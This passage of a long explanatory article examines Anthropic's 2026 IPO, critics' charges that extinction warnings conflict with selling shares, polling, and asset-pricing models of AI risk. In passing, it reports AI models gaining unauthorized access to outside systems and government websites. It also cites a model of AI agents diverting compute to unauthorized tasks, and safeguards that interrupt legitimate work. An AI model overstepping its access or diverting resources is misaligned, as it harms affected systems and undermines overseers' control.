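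The buyers were also unrepresentative of investors as a whole. Anthropic sold less than a tenth of the company, and that week Altman said demand for AI shares far outstripped supply, Stan reports. When shares are scarce, the most optimistic buyers tend to set the price. People who fear AI can decline to buy, but that does little to lower the price if enough optimists remain. Some buyers, such as Anthropic's suppliers, also had business reasons to buy.

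The first day of trading is also poor evidence that fear helped sell the shares. A 17% gain is ordinary, because banks usually set the offer price below what they expect the market to pay. By Jay Ritter's count, US IPOs since 1980 have closed on their first day at an average of a little under 20% above the offer price. Anthropic's rapid growth alone could explain the demand. A better test would compare two similar AI companies where only one company's leaders had warned of extinction. OpenAI's planned 2027 listing won't allow that comparison, because Altman has also warned of extinction.

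### What critics said that week

The day before trading began, Warren wrote on X that Anthropic had failed to answer for the potential threats to Americans' retirements and the financial system, and that "Trump's regulators are asleep at the switch." She wanted the SEC to protect investors and Congress to act quickly on safeguards for advanced AI, Direct Message News reports. This is probably the closest any member of Congress came to asking for the sale to be blocked, but she did not say what the SEC should do. She was right to leave AI safeguards to Congress. Her criticism of the regulators will be easier to judge once the SEC publishes its staff's comments.

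Sanders was more concerned with OpenAI that week. On November 16 he welcomed California's lawsuit accusing the company of endangering the public and repeated his demand for a pause.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning in public about AI that improves itself while going "pedal to the metal" on it in private. Sacks made much the same accusation that week, arguing that Anthropic was racing toward self-improving AI faster than anyone, though he and Tegmark wanted opposite things from the government. However, the company's plans were already public by then, because its prospectus described them.

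Common Dreams' *Public Warning* (2026) quotes another critic, a campaigner for taxing the new fortunes, who feared that AI money would mean "billions more to shape the rules." The fear is reasonable, since Anthropic had already said in June that it would spend substantial money promoting its own legislative proposal. On November 20, watchdog groups urged lawmakers to rule out any taxpayer bailout of the industry, according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’* (2026).

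Demonstrators gathered on November 19 at the Nasdaq site in New York and outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Amodei rang the opening bell and promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment of AI, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control, and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure." In September he had offered to limit Anthropic's speed only if its competitors did the same. The passage Direct Message News quotes from the ceremony contains no such condition, but Anthropic would still decide how long was necessary.

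## How Washington, the companies and the public responded to the criticism

By October 2026, some people in Washington wanted AI executives to talk less. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, an Axios article of October 24, Curi (2026) cited sources close to the White House and Congress who saw the executives as a growing political liability. The sources wished AI founders would act like the heads of other industries and just build their products safely. Curi quoted three named lawmakers and Moreno's letter to Amodei, but much of the article relied on anonymous sources.

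### On and off the record

Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, told Axios that the industry was "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell AI's value to the public. He found it hard to imagine a group more out of touch with everyday Americans.

Curtis thought the companies were bad at promoting AI, but Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, thought Sam Altman was too relaxed about the harm it might do. Khanna objected that chief executives like Altman were asking the world to accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits. "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe," he said.

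With the midterms ten days away, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted Democrats to campaign against the industry's political money and data centers, and to "go on offense to protect workers and kids." He did not mention extinction in the remarks Curi quoted.

The anonymous sources were mostly the ones who wanted the executives to be quiet; none of the three asked for that. These sources may have been franker, but readers can't judge how many there were or what interests they had. One, describing conversations with congressional offices, said people were waking up on Monday mornings thinking "these guys are awful, we've had enough."

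The administration was friendlier in public. On September 28, Gold (2026) predicted in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* that the technology executives visiting that week were "more likely to be fêted than reprimanded." Trump hosted Amodei and Zuckerberg at the White House the next day.

### Friday-night news

Curi also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI regularly released bad news on Friday nights and important blog posts on weekends. Regulators wondered whether the companies were trying to correct damaging stories quietly before their IPOs, or whether their teams were just inexperienced in Washington.

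Anthropic provided the best example for the suspicious explanation. Amodei went to the September 29 meeting without disclosing safety incidents in which the company's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told US officials about them on October 8 and published a blog post the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Axios. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. Both accounts could be true, depending on how much the company knew on September 29.

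Anthropic could not have kept the subject from investors for long by publishing on a Friday evening, a traditional time to bury bad news. It disclosed in its prospectus, which became public 17 days after the blog post, that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The theory that the timing was meant to bury the news fits Amodei's weekend essay on slowing down even less well, since he discussed it on television the next day. OpenAI planned no listing that year, so it had less reason to manage the news for investors.

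Administration officials also complained about a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws, although the company had broadly opposed overriding them. It also drew a backlash for defining a catastrophic incident as one causing at least 50 deaths. Although the number sounds callous, any law that imposes special duties after a catastrophe has to define the term, and state laws in California and elsewhere also do so partly by deaths.

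### How Amodei and OpenAI defended themselves

Amodei had been denying accusations about his motives for more than a year. In a July 2025 podcast, he denied wanting to control the AI industry and expressed anger at being called a "doomer," Fortune (2025) reported. He linked both his hurry to build useful AI and his warnings about AI to his father's death.

He answered the charge of hype in a Bloomberg interview published on June 10, 2026, nine days after Anthropic announced its draft registration statement. According to the summary with the transcript of *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), he said his warnings were a call for society to respond, not "doom marketing." He compared himself to Leo Szilard rather than J. Robert Oppenheimer. Szilard, a physicist, urged the US government to begin work on the atomic bomb and later petitioned against using it on Japan without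 warning.

The same interview helps explain why the suspicion persisted. Amodei recalled that some companies with early access to an Anthropic model had called it "a super weapon" and asked him not to release it. This was a warning, but also remarkable praise for the product. He added that he had expected Anthropic to lead AI companies in revenue and valuation at about that time, "and indeed, it has happened." Because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, this boast probably carried more legal risk than the warning.

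*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) describes a fuller defense that Amodei gave on X in August. He said his essays covered AI's benefits as fully as its risks, and that social media clips made him sound gloomier than he was. He blamed the public's dislike of AI on a long-standing "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry. He thought people would dismiss an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer, so until the company had real results, it should be honest about the risks. He called honesty "the right thing on the merits" and thought it might also earn more trust than avoiding the subject.

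His point about the clips is only partly convincing. He did write a long essay about AI's benefits, but he himself put the chance of disaster at 25% and forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

Ma noticed that Amodei had recently softened the jobs forecast, calling AI a multiplier of output, and that Altman had made a similar change as both companies headed for IPOs. But Amodei had also repeated the forecast in the June interview. If they did change their message for investors, they must have thought fear would hurt a share sale, which is the opposite of the doom-marketing theory. They may also have been thinking of voters, or they may have changed their minds.

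OpenAI's reply to Curi was blander. A spokesperson said the company had engaged with both parties, the administration and statehouses, and was "talking with people around the country" about AI's benefits. This is close to what Curtis and Moreno wanted, but it doesn't address whether the warnings were hype. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblymember, called OpenAI's policy proposals vague and said the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

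### Jensen Huang and Nvidia

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was the most prominent executive to reject the warnings. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI. In July Huang had called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense," according to Direct Message News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls AI extinction talk 'complete nonsense'* (2026). He also suggested that some companies could benefit from rules written in their favor, but did not name Anthropic or OpenAI.

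Huang went further in a CBS interview in September, putting the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0% and calling such predictions irresponsible. Given who was spreading the fear, he said, "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons," though he admitted he didn't know what the reasons were (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). That week he told an audience at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, that there had been "enough predictions" and that predictions of doom "are hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He also called the fears a "distraction" that was "not grounded on science" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*).

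Huang accepted that there were real safety problems and wanted companies to put their engineers to work on them. In October, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) reported that Nvidia was stepping in to prevent further breaches by AI agents.

His estimate of zero is hard to defend. Nobody has a scientific method for showing that the chance is exactly 0%, and Evan Hubinger has none for showing that it is above 10%. The estimate of zero also leaves out the years after 2030, which Hubinger's included.

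Huang argued that the companies were "not asking for more laws" and wanted to be "relieved of the laws we do have." He was wrong that they weren't asking for more laws, because Amodei had called in June for mandatory testing and for a government power to block models. There is some support for his other claim. Competitors who agree to limit their speed might need protection from antitrust law, and a few weeks later Anthropic's draft bill turned out to override some state laws.

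Selling chips to AI developers had made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world, and a slowdown in training could reduce those sales. Amodei also wanted to restrict its sales to China. Yet in November Nvidia agreed to buy shares in Anthropic, whose leader Huang had come close to accusing of bad faith. Huang's financial interest does not prove him wrong, but he would have little reason to object if people judged his reassurances by the standard he applied to Amodei's warnings.

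### Press comment

Journalists disagreed about whether frightening people is good business. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), published in March, argued that making AI sound immensely powerful and dangerous helps companies raise money, because it suggests that only a few of them can build it safely, but frightens consumers. Michael Serazio wrote in Fortune in October that a warning of extinction can also serve as a pitch for the technology's extraordinary power (Serazio, 2026, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*). An IPO complicates the Axios argument because retail investors are also consumers.

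Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, thought Amodei had not gone far enough and "still wants it both ways." She noted that he had said on television that he agreed with Coxon. If he truly did, she argued, he would halt Anthropic's most advanced research, above all its work on AI that can build its own successors. She pointed out that leading biologists called for a voluntary moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments in 1974.

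Olson argued that a halt would not ruin the business. Many companies prefer small, cheap models, she wrote, and most haven't worked out how to use the AI they already have. Anthropic could become something like an IT provider that helps them do so. That might be a good business, but it probably wouldn't be worth $1.5 trillion or be able to use all the computing power Anthropic had committed to buy. Her proposal would have cost investors a lot of money, but that is a poor reason to reject it if Coxon was right.

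### What the polls found

The share of Americans who feared extinction depended heavily on the question. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13, with a margin of error of two percentage points. A third saw a "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI, according to WOND Radio's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), a reprint of ABC's report. That view was held by 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans. Far more respondents, 73%, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Overall, 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good.

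Milder wording produced higher numbers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival." Two weeks earlier, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a figure between the other two. A person who sees a small but real chance of extinction could tell Quinnipiac they were concerned and still answer no to ABC's question.

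Most people wanted AI companies to go more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). When Quinnipiac offered respondents several options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Requiring independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, had 86% support. The typical respondent was thus closer to Amodei's stated position than to Huang's or Sanders's.

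That did not make people trust Amodei or his peers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Since 73% of the same respondents were concerned about human survival, at least 47% must have held both views.

No major pollster appears to have asked whether AI leaders mean their warnings. The closest question came in May, when Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) quoted Elon Musk calling AI a "fundamental existential risk." The warning resonated with many respondents, but a majority didn't trust Musk to manage the danger. Someone might distrust him in this way and still believe his warning is sincere.

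Murphy may have been right that Democrats had an opportunity on AI, but they had not yet taken it. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll that asked which party people trusted to do a better job handling AI, 26% said the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither. The share answering "neither" was higher for AI than for any of the other 12 issues in the question, including corruption.

### Did the criticism change anything?

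Amodei kept speaking publicly despite the advice to talk less. In the six weeks after the Axios article, he made a public promise at the Nasdaq opening, argued on X about human control of AI, and proposed legislation to slow AI development.

Amodei's position on slowing down changed over the year. In June he told ABC News that a pause would work only if every relevant developer agreed to it, including those in hostile countries, and if others could verify that they had stopped. He also said, "I don't trust China at all" (Leath, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*), but he thought the world should "at least try." In a September essay, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits first. By December he was asking for a law. The essay was the largest step, and it came more than three weeks before Moreno's letter, so political criticism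 of the share sale is unlikely to have caused it.

Anthropic's draft bill is a better example of criticism having an effect. The October draft was weaker than Amodei's June proposal because it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. But these critics wanted stricter rules, and their complaint was not about investors.

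Amodei also became quicker to respond. He is not known to have replied publicly to Moreno or Warren, but on November 25 he responded to an Axios story the day it was published. Axios had reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to surrender some of its autonomy to superintelligent AI. Amodei wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will" (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). He thought AI should be accountable to legitimate democratic processes, but he saw no problem with letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, also said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

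By then several senators were angrier about Congress's inaction than about the executives' warnings. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic had told Axios that recent breakthroughs raised doubts about whether the companies could safely release future models. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, cited the alarm inside the companies as a reason to put independent examiners there immediately. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the subject until the next year. The senators would have had less evidence to cite if the people inside the companies had kept quiet, as Curi's sources wanted their leaders to do.

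Amodei's proposed legislation did not satisfy the people who most wanted a slowdown. On December 1, Common Dreams reported that AI safety experts thought it would still allow dangerous progress. Greg Casar, who was promoting his own bill with Sanders, said the country "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

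## Does warning of extinction conflict with selling shares?

Moreno asked how Amodei could want people's savings while warning them of extinction. It sounds like a single accusation, but the critics made at least four different ones:

- The companies don't believe their own warnings. David Sacks, Ted Cruz and Jensen Huang all suggested that the fear served some other purpose.
- The companies believe the warnings but shouldn't voice them so alarmingly. This was Moreno's view.
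- The companies believe the warnings and should therefore stop building. Bernie Sanders and Parmy Olson argued this.
- The companies believe the warnings but leave investors or the public unprotected. Elizabeth Warren and Mark Levine worried mainly about investors, and Bhaskar Chakravorti about everyone else.

Nobody can consistently make all four criticisms. If Amodei is only pretending to fear AI, Sanders can't accuse him of knowingly endangering people, and Warren can't accuse him of selling a danger he recognizes. Evidence that his fear is sincere rebuts Sacks's criticism but supports Sanders's.

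AI could be dangerous even if Amodei were lying about his fears. Sanders couldn't then use Amodei's words as an admission that AI is dangerous, but he could still call for a pause by citing the attack on Hugging Face or people with no shares to sell, such as Yoshua Bengio.

### What it would take to prove each accusation

To show that the companies are insincere, critics would need something like private messages in which executives mocked the warnings or planned them to lift the share price. No critic has produced any. Anthropic's history suggests that it is sincere. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that its founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Anthropic also had a safety team before it had a product. But it now employs more than 5,000 people, who presumably don't all believe the same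 thing.

Moreno could be right about the tone even if nothing is wrong with the sale. Anthropic could have used a milder tone all year and still sold the same shares with the same prospectus, because the law would still have required it to disclose the risk.

Anthropic's main defense is that a careful company makes AI safer by building it, and Sanders's demand depends on whether that is true. Investors got a prospectus, the right to sue over errors in it, and the choice not to buy, but people who bought nothing got none of these protections.

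### Inconsistency, hypocrisy and conflict of interest

Offering shares as a good investment while warning that AI may kill everyone is unsettling but not logically inconsistent, because both claims can be true. For example, an investor might expect a 90% chance of getting rich and a 10% chance of being killed by AI.

Hypocrisy means breaking a standard that you claim to follow or demand of others. Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down but offered to limit Anthropic's speed only if its rivals did the same, so he broke no promise by carrying on in the meantime. His claim on the day of the IPO is easier to test. According to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026), he compared recent progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200. He said Anthropic had chosen to drive at 90 and spend the rest of its capacity on building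 models "in the right way."

Even by Amodei's own comparison, the company is moving 50% faster than before. If it were releasing models as fast as it could build them, the charge of hypocrisy would be justified. The outside evaluators whom he promised employee-like access would be well placed to find out whether it is.

A conflict of interest is the easiest of these faults to establish, because it doesn't require proof of Amodei's motives or of a broken promise. The people who decide whether an Anthropic model is safe to release own shares that will probably be worth more if it sells well. That is a good reason to have someone without shares check their work, though it doesn't prove they decide badly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, is a partial remedy. When a model is ready for release, the conflict gives staff a reason to play down the danger, which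 is the opposite of what Sacks accused them of.

### What a 10% chance of disaster does to an $83 share

Suppose an investor has $83. She can buy one Anthropic share at the offer price or put the money into a fund that owns shares in every other large company. She plans to sell in ten years, when she expects the Anthropic share to be worth $100 on average and the fund investment to be worth $95. Then she learns that there is a 10% chance of disaster before she can sell.

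| What she believes | Average value of the Anthropic share | Average value of the fund holding |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster | $100 | $95 |
| 10% chance of extinction | $90 | $85.50 |
| 10% chance of a disaster that ruins only Anthropic | $90 | $95 |

A 10% chance of extinction lowers the expected value of Anthropic shares and of the fund by a tenth each, so an investor who already preferred Anthropic still prefers it. She would prefer it even if the chance were 25% or 60%. But a 10% chance of a disaster that wipes out Anthropic, and that she and the rest of the economy survive, lowers the expected value of Anthropic shares alone, so she should buy the fund.

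If $83 was the right price before counting the risk of that smaller disaster, counting it lowers the right price to $74.70. Investors may already have counted the risk, in which case the shares would have been worth about $92 without it.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give the general version of the extinction result. In standard finance theory, the price of an asset is the average of its payoff in each possible future, after multiplying each payoff by what a dollar in that future is worth to investors today. Economists call this multiplier the stochastic discount factor, or M. If everyone is dead, nobody values a dollar and M is zero. For two assets, A and B, that pay out on the same date:

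Price of A ÷ price of B = average of (M × payoff of A) ÷ average of (M × payoff of B), counting only futures where M is above zero

Futures that end in extinction add nothing to either asset's price, so each price is the chance of survival multiplied by an average over the futures in which people survive. The chance of survival is the same for both assets, so it cancels when one price is divided by the other.

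This depends on some assumptions that may be false for an AI company. One is that extinction is equally likely whether or not AI succeeds commercially. Suppose the investor valued her Anthropic share at $100 by averaging two equally likely futures. If AI disappoints, the share is worth $20 and the fund holding $80. If AI booms, they are worth $180 and $110. Now suppose that AI can kill everyone only if it becomes very powerful. The 10% chance of extinction then falls entirely within the boom, leaving a 40% chance of a boom that people survive. The share is now worth $82 on average and the fund holding $84, so she should switch to the fund.

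The formula still works in this case, but news about extinction has changed what she expects if she survives. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper that a Federal Reserve economist had AI agents write, makes a similar point. In its model, a higher chance of extinction narrows the gap between the valuations of AI stocks and other stocks, because it removes some of the futures in which AI stocks would do best.

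If extinction is more likely in 2036 than in 2028, investors also have reason to prefer a company that pays large dividends now over one whose profits are mostly far off, because they can spend the dividends before then. Anthropic does not pay large dividends now.

The 10% fall in the other case also rests on assumptions. The disaster has to make the shares worthless without affecting the rest of the market, and the investor must not have all her savings in Anthropic. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) explains that investors can protect themselves against one company's ruin by owning many companies, so they don't need a higher return for bearing that risk. If an accident at Anthropic led governments to shut down every AI developer and the whole market crashed, investors would lose their Anthropic money when their other investments had fallen too, so they would want a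 discount bigger than 10%.

### Why save for a future that may not come?

Extinction matters more to someone choosing between investing and spending. A person who expects to be dead in ten years has little reason to buy either Anthropic shares or the fund. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that if many people came to expect extinction, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over a decade is about 1% a year, so in a simple model savers would want roughly one percentage point more interest.

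Higher interest rates would make it more expensive for every company, including Anthropic, to raise money. If a share's whole value came from a payout ten years away, the extra interest would cut its price today by about 10%, from $83 to around $74.70, but it would cut the price of the fund by the same proportion.

Chow and colleagues also found that interest rates can't show whether investors expect AI to cause extinction or to make them much richer. Either expectation gives people less reason to save, which pushes rates up. The effect on share prices is harder to predict, because rapid growth would raise companies' profits but higher interest rates would make those future profits worth less today.

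So far, bond markets have not moved as they would be expected to if investors increasingly feared extinction. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either the growth investors expected or the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome. If it was the chance, it fell by about a tenth of a percentage point. An extreme outcome could be extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters.

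AI may instead be lowering yields by moving wealth to rich people who save a lot, or by improving the government's finances and making its bonds safer. Fear of a disaster that people would survive could also lower yields, because safe bonds are especially valuable in hard times. Investors might therefore be worried about catastrophic risks without worrying much about existential ones. The study also ends nine months before Coxon and Hubinger gave their warnings.

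### Anthropic's defense: better us than them

Anthropic tells people who want it to stop that having a careful company at the frontier is better than leaving it to others. A spokesperson told Nolan that it wanted to start "a race to the top on safety" by proving it was "possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially." Rivals would then have to compete on safety too. Before ringing the opening bell at the Nasdaq, Amodei said there was "a gigantic difference" between ignoring safety and being "obsessed" with it, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

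The defense is that someone will build very powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does, and that a careful developer can make the result safer by studying the newest models, setting an example and advising governments. On this view, the developer can do this only if its own models are among the best, which costs tens of billions of dollars a year, and selling shares is an ordinary way to raise that much.

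If all of that is true, the warning is consistent with the share offer, and the danger is a reason to raise the money.

The last step is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic didn't need the stock market to get started or to reach the frontier. It had already raised $141 billion and spent very little of it, by Mowshowitz's account. The IPO makes more sense as a way to pay future expenses, though $81.3 billion covers only about a tenth of what the company has committed to spend on computing.

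The most serious objection is that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. Suppose the chance of disaster would be 20% without Anthropic. With Anthropic in the race, its rivals cut corners, so the chance is 24% if one of them builds the most powerful AI first, but only 10% if Anthropic does. Anthropic then makes the world safer only if its chance of winning is above about 29%. But if its example makes the rivals more careful, so that the chance of disaster if one of them wins falls to 18%, the world is safer even if Anthropic never wins.

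These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate what the disagreement is about. Amodei thinks Anthropic makes its competitors more careful. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed." More than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the IPO to demand a ban on AI that autonomously builds more powerful AI. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's business plan depends on developing such AI.

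Some evidence supports the idea of a race to the top, in which companies copy each other's safety commitments. Anthropic published its pledge to pause in 2023, and in 2025 Meta published a pledge to stop development. But by August 2026 Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge and Meta had weakened its own, so companies may also follow each other in abandoning or weakening commitments.

In early September, Anthropic competed on convenience while OpenAI advertised caution. OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards on its new model Astra might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic announced that its own new models would interrupt users less, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This doesn't prove that Anthropic had become less careful, because better safeguards can also reduce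 interruptions by raising fewer false alarms.

Shareholders may add to the pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts could decide that Anthropic was "slow and too safe" even if it had made the right call. Huamani reports that Amodei described safety and progress as one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company." According to Nolan, Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the first close but had fallen closer to $1 trillion by November 28. If it fell to $1 trillion, the shares would trade at about $55, and employees who had counted on them might be less patient with a delayed release.

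The argument is also convenient for Amodei, who concludes that the responsible thing to do is to build the technology that is making him and his colleagues rich. Convenient arguments can be correct, but people tend to check them less carefully. Any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals could make the same argument. Anthropic's founders decided that OpenAI was not careful enough and started a competitor. Coxon later decided that Anthropic was not careful enough either, and he left the industry instead of starting a third company.

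Anthropic could make its defense more convincing by saying in advance what would prove that defense wrong. It might name a test result that would make it stop even if its rivals did not, or a date by which its rivals should have become safer. Its 2023 pledge did some of this before the company withdrew it.

### Do the warnings help raise money?

Some journalists have argued that warnings can help a company raise money by making its product sound powerful. Warnings can also build a company's reputation. The State of AI described existential risk as an "unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss during its first five years, because it set the company apart as the safety-conscious developer. That reputation attracted staff, including Coxon.

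Some fears about AI may give people a reason to buy shares in AI companies. In Chen's model, people who worry that AI will take away their income buy AI stocks as insurance, because the stocks would rise when their wages fell. If the chance of such an upheaval is 1% in each period, AI stocks in the model trade at roughly twice the price of other stocks relative to their dividends. Amodei's warnings about jobs could therefore increase demand for his company's shares, but his warnings about extinction should reduce it, because investors would not be alive to benefit from the insurance.

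Warnings also hurt the company that issues them, because they encourage legislators to restrict its product and a victim's lawyers can quote them. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation," Chakravorti reports. If one of its models helped someone make a weapon, Anthropic would struggle to claim that nobody had foreseen the danger. Axios predicted in June that some investors might also value the stock less because the company has a legal duty to consider more than profit.

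Anthropic's IPO doesn't settle whether warning of extinction conflicts with selling shares. Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the company sold more shares than the 825 million it had planned, and at a higher price than the expected $70 to $78. The warnings didn't scare off enough buyers to spoil the sale, but they might still have lowered the price. Krudy quotes two doubters, who gave ordinary reasons and didn't mention extinction. An investment chief found the valuation "too rich for our tastes" and questioned the size of the market and the strength of Anthropic's defenses against competitors, and the billionaire investor Ken Fisher noted that shares often become cheaper long after an IPO.

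The warnings probably helped Anthropic more when it was small and needed to stand out and hire idealistic researchers. By late 2026 it had customers and revenue to show investors, and legislators had begun to write bills based on what its staff said. That September, a company that cared only about its share price would have had good reason to stop the warnings, but Amodei published an essay asking for a slowdown.

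### People who bought nothing

Direct Message News wrote of extinction that "nobody can buy out of the downside." Everyone who paid $83 for a share chose to take a risk, but their neighbors face the same risk of extinction and get no shares.

This objection depends on whether the danger is real, not on what Amodei believes. The share price can't show whether it is, because investors comparing two stocks can ignore a disaster that would destroy both. A government should still take that disaster into account. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) modeled a planner who wants the best for society as a whole, and found that the planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even an almost negligible-looking risk of extinction.

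Markets can also fail when the possible disaster is smaller than extinction. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies whose AI agents divert some of their computing power to unauthorized tasks. The more the agents divert in total, the more likely it is that a disaster will destroy part of everyone's income. Each investor allows for that risk but treats it as fixed, because one more investment hardly changes it. Investors can therefore collectively invest too much in AI, and a small coordinated cut in investment would leave people better off.

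The result doesn't always hold. When Pinter added a second industry, expanding AI in one could lower the total risk by raising prices in the other and drawing its AI agents back to useful work. The one-industry result supports Amodei's call for companies to slow down together. It is less useful as an excuse for a company refusing to slow down on its own, because the companies in the model are all tiny, unlike Anthropic.

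Chakravorti is concerned with harm that has already happened. He and Oxfam have assembled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. His examples include a doctor in Poland whose skills declined through relying on an algorithm, and a content moderator in Kenya who had the traumatic job of labeling toxic material. The second prospectus he proposes, a "Public Risk Statement," would tell people more about such harms, but disclosure alone would not give them a say in whether to accept the risks.

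Blocking the share sale wouldn't have obtained the public's consent, since Anthropic was imposing the same risk when it was private. For dangers that everyone shares, consent usually comes through government. People who live under a flight path never agreed to have planes overhead, but they can vote for the legislators who decide how safe a plane must be. Amodei's June proposal, modeled on aircraft certification, would have given the public a similar say over AI, but Congress had not passed it by the start of December.

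As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh the interests of people who own none of its shares but are "materially affected by our conduct," as it wrote on the cover of its registration statement. But under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. In a listed company of this size, they must together own at least $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price.
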